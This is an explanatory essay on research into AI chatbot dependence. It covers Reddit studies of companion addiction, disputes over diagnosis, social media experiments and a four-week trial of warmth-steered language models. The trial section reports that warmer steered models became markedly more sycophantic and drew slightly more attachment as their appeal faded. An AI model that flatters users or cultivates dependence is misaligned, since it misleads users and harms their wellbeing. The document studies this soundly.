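Seven of the nine signs of gambling disorder could apply to chatbot users. The other two, chasing losses and relying on others for money, have no obvious equivalent for most of them. Some users describe several of the seven signs. Researchers at the University of British Columbia studied 334 Reddit posts and comments about chatbot addiction, and UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot* (2026) reports that users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. Others had tried to quit and failed, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*.

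These four signs would be enough for a diagnosis if one person had them all within a year and they caused serious impairment or distress. But posts from different people can't show how often that happens. People who post about being addicted are also a poor guide to how common the problem is among users in general.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, worked on a larger scale. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between users and AI companions. The model also identified the role the companion played in each exchange, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and looked for six signs of addiction:

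- the activity dominates the person's thoughts
- they use it to change their mood
- they need more of it over time
- they feel distress without it
- it causes conflict in their life
- they relapse after quitting

Using the companion to change one's mood was the most common sign overall, and appeared in 38% of exchanges with companions acting as romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with companions in practical roles, appearing in 25% of exchanges with coaches and 19% with guardians, which protect users from harmful behaviour. This is surprising if romance is what makes companions risky, but it might reflect what people write about, since someone who goes to a chatbot for coaching is likely to mention work and personal goals that aren't going well.

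The study can't show how many people are addicted, because it counts signs of addiction per exchange and does not follow anyone over time. The model's labels for these signs matched those of human annotators 80% of the time. Some of the labels also seem to apply to ordinary infatuation. One user sent a companion chatbot a photo of a burrito and was left blushing and too distracted to work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, a changed mood and a preoccupation with the chatbot, but many people in the first weeks of a romance would show both.

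*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They compared what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured with strict definitions of attachment and problematic use. Attachment in the psychological sense required that a person want to stay close to someone, turn to them when upset, feel secure enough because of them to explore the world, and be distressed at separation. Problematic use meant losing control, letting the activity crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction, though people did form bonds that mattered to them.

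This finding concerns the quality of the evidence and doesn't settle whether some users are addicted. The 12 studies covered both chatbots and physical robots and were not an exhaustive set. The reviewers had lost the detailed records of their original search and had to recheck their sources.

Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli, 2026), identified eight studies of emotional dependence on AI and found that five used frameworks designed for addiction, although they were looking at something closer to attachment. The other three measured dependence as an emotional relationship. A high score in the five studies might therefore mean that someone can't stop using the chatbot, or only that they are fond of it.

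### Enthusiasm or illness?

Critics say this kind of research treats ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that there is too little evidence that chatbot use causes the serious harm or impairment needed to call it an addiction.

An experiment by Liam Satchell and colleagues (2020) shows how easily questionnaires can misclassify people as addicted. The researchers reworded questions from social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. Under the scoring rules used in studies of social media, 69% of participants counted as addicted to their friends. Questions about missing someone, thinking about them often or seeing them to feel better can't distinguish a disorder from a friendship. The same problem arises with AI companions, which many people use as friends.

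People who use a chatbot to cope are the hardest cases to classify. Gambling when distressed is one of the DSM's nine signs of gambling disorder. But in a 2017 paper, Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed that behaviour should not count as an addiction if it is a way of coping with another problem, because they wanted to avoid labelling common behaviour as illness. Under their rule, a widow who talks to a companion chatbot for hours because she is grieving would not be addicted, even if the habit was hurting her, and treatment would focus on her grief. Under the DSM approach, using the chatbot to cope with grief would count as one sign of a disorder.

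Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher on the UBC study, replies to doubters that AI addiction is real, spreading and already harmful in many ways. But harm doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The widow may be worse off than she would have been without the companion, whether or not a psychiatrist would call her addicted.

Sports betting can harm people who are never diagnosed with gambling disorder. Epic Research's *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60% in States That Legalized* (2026) reports that doctors in states that legalised betting diagnosed the disorder in 4.8 of every 100,000 adult patients in the first quarter of 2026, up from 3.0 in the same quarter of 2018. Many gamblers never seek a diagnosis, and doctors may have become more alert to the problem. But diagnosed cases are too rare to account for a fall of several points in a whole state's average credit score. *Is legal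 online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment* (Dolan, 2026) describes an eight-year insurance study that linked legal online betting to modest increases in treatment for depression and anxiety, which a count of gambling disorders would not include.

The label still matters in practice because a diagnosis can help someone get treatment, but can also lead a doctor to treat the chatbot use and overlook the loneliness behind it. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, suggests a narrower test. A strong bond with an AI may support a person's life, and becomes a concern when the person repeatedly can't adapt to changes in it and suffers serious consequences. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established condition.

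### Is a chatbot like a slot machine?

| | Slot machine | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Unpredictable, and most spins lose | Nearly every message gets an agreeable reply |
| Wait for a result | Seconds | Seconds |
| Cost of carrying on | Money on every spin | Mostly time |
| Natural stopping point | Running out of money | None, apart from sleep or a usage limit |
| What a person who quits loses | An activity | A character who seems to know them |

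Chatbots and slot machines both respond within seconds and can keep going for as long as the user does. They differ mainly in how they reward users. The UBC researchers attribute chatbot dependence to what they call the "genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they ask for, at once and with almost no effort. Slot machine players lose most of the time and can't predict when they will win. Chatbot dependence therefore suggests that a product can create a lasting habit without unpredictable rewards.

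But cigarettes deliver nicotine reliably, and smokers still find it hard to quit. Skinner's results suggest only that a habit built on reliable rewards should fade faster once the rewards stop. This matches what happened to Ayrin, the nursing student who drifted away from her ChatGPT boyfriend after it began agreeing with everything she said. It is less reassuring for someone whose chatbot stays agreeable while their friendships lapse, because the reward never stops.

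Some companion apps also borrow from games and gambling. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes unlockable rewards and chatbots that act needy, and reports signs of withdrawal among Replika users. Many apps also let people regenerate a reply they don't like, which brings back some of the slot machine's uncertainty because the next reply may be better.

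Chatbots are less dangerous than gambling in one way, because users don't stake money. They can't lose a house in one night, and they have no losses to chase. But the lack of money at stake also makes the harm harder to judge. A gambler can see on a bank statement how much money the habit has cost, but there is no record of the phone call a user would have made to a friend if they hadn't spent the evening with a chatbot.

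The comparison with gambling can't show whether the urge to use an AI companion outgrows the pleasure of using it. Testing that requires measuring both separately in the same users over time, as researchers have since done in a month-long trial.

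## Did social media harm its users over time?

Researchers have studied social media for two decades, using methods that few studies of AI have used yet. They have paid tens of thousands of people to leave Facebook and Instagram, and have compared whole colleges before and after Facebook arrived. On average, they find that social media modestly harms adults' mental health. It is harder to say whether social media passes the three-part test (an early gain, a later loss, and a loss that leads to more use), because most experiments measure the harm at a single point, after people have already used social media for years.

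### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked each person how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was $100. Among people willing to do it for $102 or less, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and let the rest use Facebook as usual.

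Deactivating their accounts freed about an hour a day for users. They spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

Several weeks after the payments ended, people who had been paid to deactivate Facebook for a month were still using the app about 22% less than the comparison group. When the researchers asked again how much money they would need to leave Facebook, they also asked for less, by as much as 14%. The month away may have weakened the habit or shown people that they missed Facebook less than they had expected. Either way, the amount they first asked for probably overstated what Facebook was worth to them.

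### A larger experiment in 2020

Before the 2020 presidential election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run a much larger deactivation experiment. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

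Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain because, although statistically significant on its own, it is not significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes tested. The Facebook effect would move a person only from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about a fifth as large.

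Over a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes less on it each day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes less on it and moved essentially all of that time to other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compared using Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with spending time away from apps. If the other apps do similar harm, people would gain more from leaving all these apps than this experiment suggests.

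Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as in any other group of Instagram users. This fits public worries about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant. The benefit of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35.

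If harm built up with use, heavy users might gain the most from leaving, but they didn't gain significantly more than lighter users on either platform. Six weeks away also did no more good than four weeks away did in 2018. Neither comparison rules out a slow harm, because damage that took years to develop might not heal in six weeks. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and the heaviest users may have been among those who refused.

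### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, expanded to other colleges in stages, and admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with about 360,000 responses to a national survey of student health.

Like the research on legal sports betting, the study compared changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges that didn't have it yet. This removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of events that affect all students alike, such as a recession. It assumes that without Facebook the two groups of colleges would have changed in the same way, as they did before it arrived.

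Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

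The harm also grew with exposure. By early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had spent one full semester with access to Facebook, and a final-year student more than three. Final-year students may differ from first-years for other reasons, so the analysis adjusted for age and year of study. Students with longer access had worse mental health than others at the same college at the same time. Five semesters of access made a student about 32% more likely to have a diagnosis of depression and about 50% more likely to be in therapy for it.

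More students joining, or the same students using Facebook more heavily, could produce a similar pattern. Braghieri and colleagues favor length of exposure as the explanation, because most students joined soon after Facebook reached their college and the time each spent on it did not increase much afterwards. But their data cover at most two and a half years of access. After that, students might have learned to protect themselves, or the harm might have kept growing.

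This is the best evidence that social media's harm builds up over time, but it doesn't show an early benefit. In yearly comparisons, every estimate after Facebook's arrival pointed towards worse mental health. Students may have benefited in ways the survey didn't measure, such as keeping up with old friends. But the harm to mental health seems to have started early and then grown, so a good short trial might have found the first signs of it.

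The most likely cause of the harm is that students compared themselves with their classmates. The effect was larger for those who lived off campus, didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, or had credit card debt. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, without making those beliefs more accurate. People post about parties more often than quiet evenings, and students who are alone may not take that into account.

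*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Facebook in 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. An endless feed therefore can't have caused the harm at these colleges. Today's platforms might do more harm because they give users far more to compare themselves with, or less because much of it now comes from strangers.

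### Staying because everyone else does

The college study measured the effect on everyone at a college, including the roughly 15% who didn't join Facebook. People who stay off a platform can still lose out if their friends make plans there. To try to measure this loss, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, in three situations.

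| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 to agree | Wants $47 to agree |
| The student, after others taking part at the university have been paid to leave too | Wants $39 to agree | Wants $37 to agree |
| Everyone taking part at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would pick some offers at random and act on the answers. The researchers also promised to run the campus-wide shutdown if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up.

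TikTok looks like a valuable product in the first row, but the last row shows that the average user would pay for nobody to have it. If TikTok's existence leaves the average user $24 worse off, and being the only one to leave would make them another $55 worse off, then leaving alone would put them $79 below where they would be if nobody had it. Each student is better off staying, though most would be better off if everyone left. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Bursztyn and colleagues call the product a collective trap.

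A student can be worse off quitting TikTok alone but better off if TikTok didn't exist, so whether TikTok harms the student depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with. In deactivation experiments, participants' friends stay on the platform, so the experiments measure only the effect of quitting alone. They would miss any benefit of everyone leaving together.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for the shutdown. Among people who didn't use the platforms, the shares were 83% for TikTok and 56% for Instagram. Users who wished a platform could be switched off most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The students didn't dislike technology in general, since only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps, which work just as well for someone whose friends don't have them.

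The size of the TikTok trap is uncertain. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a four-week shutdown. Some may have wanted to take a break from TikTok with their friends and then return to it. Instagram showed the opposite pattern, with 57% saying they would prefer a world without it and 46% willing to pay for a shutdown. The students had also volunteered for a study about giving up social media, so they may have liked it less than most users do.

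### How a trap differs from present bias

A trap doesn't require weakness of will. Someone can foresee exactly how TikTok will affect them, stick to every plan they make, and still use a product they wish had never existed. This differs from present bias, in which people plan to resist a temptation but later give in.

The two problems call for different remedies. A present-biased person would pay for a limit on their own use, even if their friends carried on as before. A trapped person with good self-control would turn that limit down, because being the only one left out is the worst outcome, but would vote for a limit that applied to everyone. Many people probably have both problems. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to poor self-control, which is compatible with many of the same users being trapped.

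A trap can also produce, through a group, the feedback that the third part of the test requires. Each person who joins makes staying away a little worse for those who haven't, so more of them join. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes research in which "resistors", who dislike a platform, eventually sign up because staying away hurts their social lives too much. The first people to join usually like the product, while many later ones join to avoid being left out. A platform can therefore benefit most of its users at first and later harm many of them, even if no individual goes from gaining to losing.

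These findings are in some tension with the deactivation experiments. Students wanted about $50 to stay off a platform, but people who stayed off Facebook ended up slightly happier. The studies covered different platforms and participants, and money can compensate for losses other than happiness. People may also overestimate how much they would miss. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that some of the fear of missing out may come from misperception, and the 2018 participants valued Facebook less after a month without it.

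### The dispute over teenagers

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to a national survey that Braghieri and colleagues cite. Teenagers' mental health worsened too. The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), put much of the blame on smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers over the same period. They argue that girls suffered most.

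The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book, Odgers argued that studies mostly find small or mixed associations, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or in different ways. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about -0.06, so a teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use would typically be 0.06 standard deviations below average in well-being.

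Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this figure mixes social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They found a stronger link when they looked only at girls and social media. But a stronger correlation doesn't show whether the social media use came first. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to the 2020 deactivation data, and the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. Correlations could therefore overstate or understate the effect.

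A 2022 study by Orben, Przybylski and colleagues followed more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Higher social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Lower life satisfaction also predicted higher use a year later. A compounding harm would produce this pattern, but so could a third factor, such as trouble at home.

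Experiments can rule out such factors, but reviews of them also disagree. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published in Haidt's newsletter, criticised this result. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* also criticised it, arguing that Ferguson had averaged two opposite effects. People may feel worse in very short trials because they are going through withdrawal, and better in trials of several weeks. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data, accounting for the length of each trial, and concluded that cutting down does help.

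The argument about withdrawal is plausible, but other reviews don't clearly support it. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies of complete abstinence. It found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and no sign that longer breaks worked better. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) found a small but significant benefit in randomised trials, though it varied between studies, and called this "only weak support" for restricting use.

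The reviews may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* looked only at depression and found an improvement. Perhaps giving up social media relieves depression without making people happier, but the 2020 experiment doesn't fit this explanation, because happiness improved more than depression or anxiety did on both platforms.

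A simpler explanation is that the average effect is real but too small for most trials to detect. One of the earlier deactivation trials found a benefit of 0.02 SD among 151 people. A trial that size, using a simple comparison of two groups, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 SD or more, several times what the largest experiments have found. When individual results are this noisy, the pooled average can depend on which studies are included. The 2018 and 2020 experiments are a better guide than an average of many small ones, and they suggest that adults who leave benefit by 0.04 to 0.09 SD.

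These findings are limited evidence about 13-year-olds, because the large deactivation experiments enrolled only adults and most students in the college study were 18 or older. The two sides also disagree about what an experiment on individuals could show. Haidt argues that social media changed teenage social life as a whole, so a girl who quits while her friends stay online is more isolated than she would have been in 2005. If so, experiments that pay individuals to quit would underestimate the harm, and might even find a benefit from staying. The results on collective traps make this argument more credible.

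But the same argument makes Haidt's claim difficult to test, since a study of individuals that found no effect would no longer count against it. Testing it requires evidence from whole communities, and the best such evidence comes from college students who used Facebook before it had a feed. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019. That calculation assumes that the harm stayed the same as the product changed, and that it doesn't accumulate, which their own results make doubtful.

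The sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Haidt would restrict children's access now, since waiting could harm another generation. Odgers worries that blaming social media will draw attention and money away from other causes of distress. Courts are already deciding cases while the dispute continues, and one ended in a 2026 verdict against Meta and Google.

### What carries over to AI

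Social media probably harmed students at American colleges by leading them to compare their lives with the ones they saw online. An AI companion doesn't show its users other people's lives, and it usually praises them, so this kind of comparison should matter much less. Users might instead start to compare their friends with a companion that is always available and never seems bored. That could damage friendships, but the mechanism is different, and research on social media doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

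AI companions also seem less likely to create a collective trap. A student whose classmates all talk to chatbots doesn't miss any jokes or invitations by going without one, although the classmates may be less available. AI assistants are harder to classify. Like map apps, they are useful even if nobody else uses them. But a student graded against classmates, or a programmer competing for promotion, may fall behind by giving up an assistant that others still use. They might all learn more if they stopped together, and each still have good reason not to stop alone. Asking people the three questions that Bursztyn and colleagues put to students, but about AI, could show how many feel this way.

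Quitting Facebook gives a person back an hour a day, but an engineer who gives up an assistant may have to work longer to finish the same tasks. The engineer could feel worse throughout a deactivation experiment while getting better at writing code. Mood surveys wouldn't measure this improvement, so experiments on assistants need to test skills as well.

The social media experiments also show why it matters how people spend the time they get back. Someone who gives up an AI companion might call a friend or open TikTok, and the benefit of quitting could depend on which. Zhao and colleagues therefore recorded what people did instead when they gave up AI for two weeks.

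A study like the one on Facebook's arrival at colleges would be harder to run for AI. Facebook made some colleges wait, which gave researchers a comparison group. ChatGPT opened to the public in most countries on the same day in November 2022. Researchers could still compare schools or employers that introduced AI tools at different times, but many people in the comparison group would already be using a chatbot on their own phones.

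## Does attachment to a companion AI grow as its appeal fades?

In spring 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, paid about 2,000 British adults to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They wanted to know whether people can come to want an AI companion more while liking it less, as seems to happen in drug addiction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that they can. Over the four weeks, people found warm, friendly models less engaging but felt sadder about parting from them. Both changes were small, and there are less worrying explanations for some of the sadness.

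### Adjusting a model's warmth

To test the effect of warmth, the researchers needed several versions of one model that differed in little else. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, and built a way to adjust its warmth, a trait they call relationship-seeking. A very warm model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in them.

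A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is writing. If h stands for the activations and v for the steering vector, the next layer receives

h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the vector. At λ = +1 the researchers add the whole vector, which gives the warmest model in the trial. At λ = −1 they subtract it, which gives the coldest and most formal one. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally.

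The researchers found v by training it on thousands of AI-written examples, each with a warm reply and a cold reply to the same message. Without changing the rest of the model, they adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite.

The study steered its models instead of simply instructing them to be warm, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly, the models' warmth fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. The warmth of strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point. Users could change the unsteered model's warmth as easily as that of the instructed ones, so the main comparisons exclude it and compare the two warm versions (λ = +0.5 and +1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

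In a preliminary study of 297 people, participants found the models warmer as λ increased, and the models stayed coherent. But the models also became more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they wanted to hear. Their average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. People who had a warmer model therefore probably had a more sycophantic one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

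### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one of the five levels of warmth. They also randomly assigned the topic. Some people talked about their own lives, choosing from subjects such as health, work and relationships, while others debated British policy with an AI that argued for each proposal. The researchers gave some people an AI that remembered earlier conversations and others one that started afresh each day.

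After each five-to-ten-minute conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also rated statements about their attachment to it. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished the study, and dropout was similar in every condition.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the AI, and about a month later 1,303 of them answered further questions. The researchers recruited both groups from the same online pool but did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty.

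### Appeal and attachment over four weeks

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Average lead of warm models over cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | 5.4 points | Fell for warm models, rose for cold ones |
| How helpful it is | 0.2 points (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell for both, faster for warm models |
| Sadness at parting | 6.0 points | Rose for both, faster for warm models |
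| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points, at the end | Measured only before and after |

People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. The warm models' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while the cold models' ratings rose by slightly more. So at least half of the narrowing of the gap came from people finding the cold models more engaging over time, and the warm models' appeal faded only a little.

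Sadness at parting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose faster with warmer models, and by the last survey it had risen roughly 4 points more with the warmest model than with the coldest.

However, the increase came mainly in the final week. The same statement described a bigger loss on the last Friday, when participants were losing the AI for good, than on earlier Fridays, when they knew they would talk to it again on Monday. A person whose attachment hadn't changed since the first week could reasonably have given a higher answer. Some may also have been sad that the study was over, since 93% said they had enjoyed it. These explanations account less well for the steeper rise with warm models, because the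 study ended the same way for everyone. But someone who was already more attached to a warm model would also react more strongly to losing it, even if the attachment had stopped growing weeks before.

People felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it as the weeks went on. Both feelings declined faster with warm models, although on average they stayed higher than with cold ones. In human relationships, excitement often wears off while closeness deepens, so this loss of closeness makes the growing sadness harder to explain as an ordinary friendship settling down.

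The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end of the study, they announced that they were about to shut down the servers and offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned people nothing extra. Even so, 44% did it, compared with 28% of those who had spoken to the AI in only one session. People who said goodbye had also reported more sadness at parting, averaging 66 points against 36 for those who didn't.

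Warmth had a less clear effect on goodbyes. The rate was highest for moderately warm models but also raised for the coldest one, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people said goodbye to the coldest model because they were curious how such a formal AI would respond. About 16% of those who did so felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels. Curiosity may also have prompted some of the goodbyes to warm models.

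By the end, people who had talked to warm models were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised this inclination by 7.4 points. In the separate group, who had a single session, neither warmth nor personal conversation made a detectable difference a month later. The effect therefore seems to require repeated contact, so a short trial would have missed it.

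### Moderate warmth had the strongest effects

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of about λ = +0.5, and the warmest model had weaker effects. People may have been put off by an AI that gushed or claimed to have lived a human life, much as robots that look almost human can be unsettling. In most addictions, by contrast, a larger dose tends to produce stronger dependence. The trial had only five levels of warmth, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5.

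Most commercial models are also moderately warm. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for warmth on a 10-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the trial's model would be at λ = 0.27, between its normal behaviour and the level with the strongest effects. The scores are for single replies, so they don't show how the models behave after weeks of conversation with one person.

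The results also suggest that first impressions exaggerate how much people will keep enjoying a warm model. The warm models' lead in engagingness was nearly three times as large in the first conversation as it was after a month. Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Here, such ratings would have correctly favored the warm models, which people still preferred at the end, but would have overstated the benefit of adding warmth.

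Most people whose AI had memory noticed that it remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked the AI and only a slight effect on whether they saw it as a friend. Warmth had a much larger effect, moving ratings 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend", mostly within the first week. Warm models also seemed more personalised even when they had no memory, which may be one reason memory added so little.

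Warmth also changed people's beliefs about AI in general. After a month with a warm model, people rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and about 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings. Most still thought AI assistants were not conscious.

### Mood and mental health

Participants who discussed personal matters recorded their mood just before and after each conversation. Warm models left them feeling about 3 points better than cold models did. This benefit shrank over the month, and Kirk and colleagues call it fleeting. But by a rough calculation from the trends they report, it fell from about 3.7 points to about 2.1, so more than half remained at the end.

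These small lifts in mood didn't lead to better mental health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with other people). After four weeks, people who used warm models did not differ significantly on either score from those who used cold ones.

The average effect of warmth on emotional health plausibly lies between a loss of 0.10 SD and a gain of 0.06 SD. This range rules out a large average effect within a month, but a harm as small as the one researchers have found for Facebook could easily have gone undetected.

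People who talked with an AI about personal matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 SD worse than people who debated politics with it. Most people would expect the opposite, since the personal conversations were supposed to offer support. Perhaps dwelling on a problem every day keeps it in mind. The result may also have little to do with AI, because talking about troubles every day with anyone, or writing about them in a diary, might have the same effect.

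To see whether personal conversations had done harm, the researchers compared daily conversations on each topic with a single session. People who talked about personal matters every day were no worse off than those who had done so once, while daily political debate left people better off than a single debate, by 0.16 SD in the first version of the paper. A revised version gives 0.09 SD, but the plausible range printed beside it fits only the older figure. Kirk and colleagues conclude that personal conversations probably deprived people of a benefit rather than harming them directly.

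That conclusion relies on the groups being alike, but people who sign up for twenty sessions may differ from people who sign up for one. It is also unclear why arguing with an AI about the health service would make anyone happier. If the benefit really came from a daily routine or extra income, people discussing either topic should have received it. Something about the personal conversations must then have cancelled it out, which would mean that those conversations did cause harm.

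### The four user profiles

The researchers also looked for a minority who respond badly. They tracked each person's ratings over time and sorted people by whether their liking (how likeable and engaging they found the AI) and their wanting (how sad they were at parting) rose or fell.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 44.8% | 23.4% |
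| Wanted it less | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The worrying profile, at the top right of the table, is people who want the AI more while liking it less. They made up 23.4% of participants in the first version of the paper and 23.0% in the revised one. More than half of participants came to like their AI more, so its appeal did not fade for most people in the trial, whichever model they had.

Some people would land in the worrying profile by chance. Ratings go up and down for many reasons, such as a bad night's sleep or a dull topic. Even if nobody's feelings had changed, this random variation would make each person's two trends point up or down. If the two trends were unrelated, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four profiles. The 23% therefore can't be read as the share of people who are becoming dependent.

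Comparing the conditions avoids most of this problem, because chance should affect people with warm and cold models about equally. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

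The worrying profile was 4 or 5 percentage points more common with warm models than with cold ones. That is one extra case for every 20 users in the first version of the paper, or every 23 in the revision. The first version's figures imply shares of about 26% and 21%. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one, at one extra case for every 12 users in the first version and every 11 in the revision. Even among those who spent the month discussing politics with a cold model, the figures imply that about 18% had the profile.

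The measure's name is misleading, because the "harm" is only a pattern in people's ratings. People could fit the worrying profile without being lonelier, more depressed or unable to stop. The number also doesn't mean that one person in twenty is vulnerable and the other nineteen are safe. It would look the same if warmth had made everyone's liking fall slightly faster and everyone's sadness rise slightly faster, because some people near the borders of the profile would have crossed into it. The number may therefore restate the average trends.

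The tests of these differences were also lenient because they were one-sided. They could detect only an increase in the worrying profile, which halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, the first version's result for warmth would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.012. The result for personal conversations alone would not be, because its p-value would rise from 0.037 to about 0.07.

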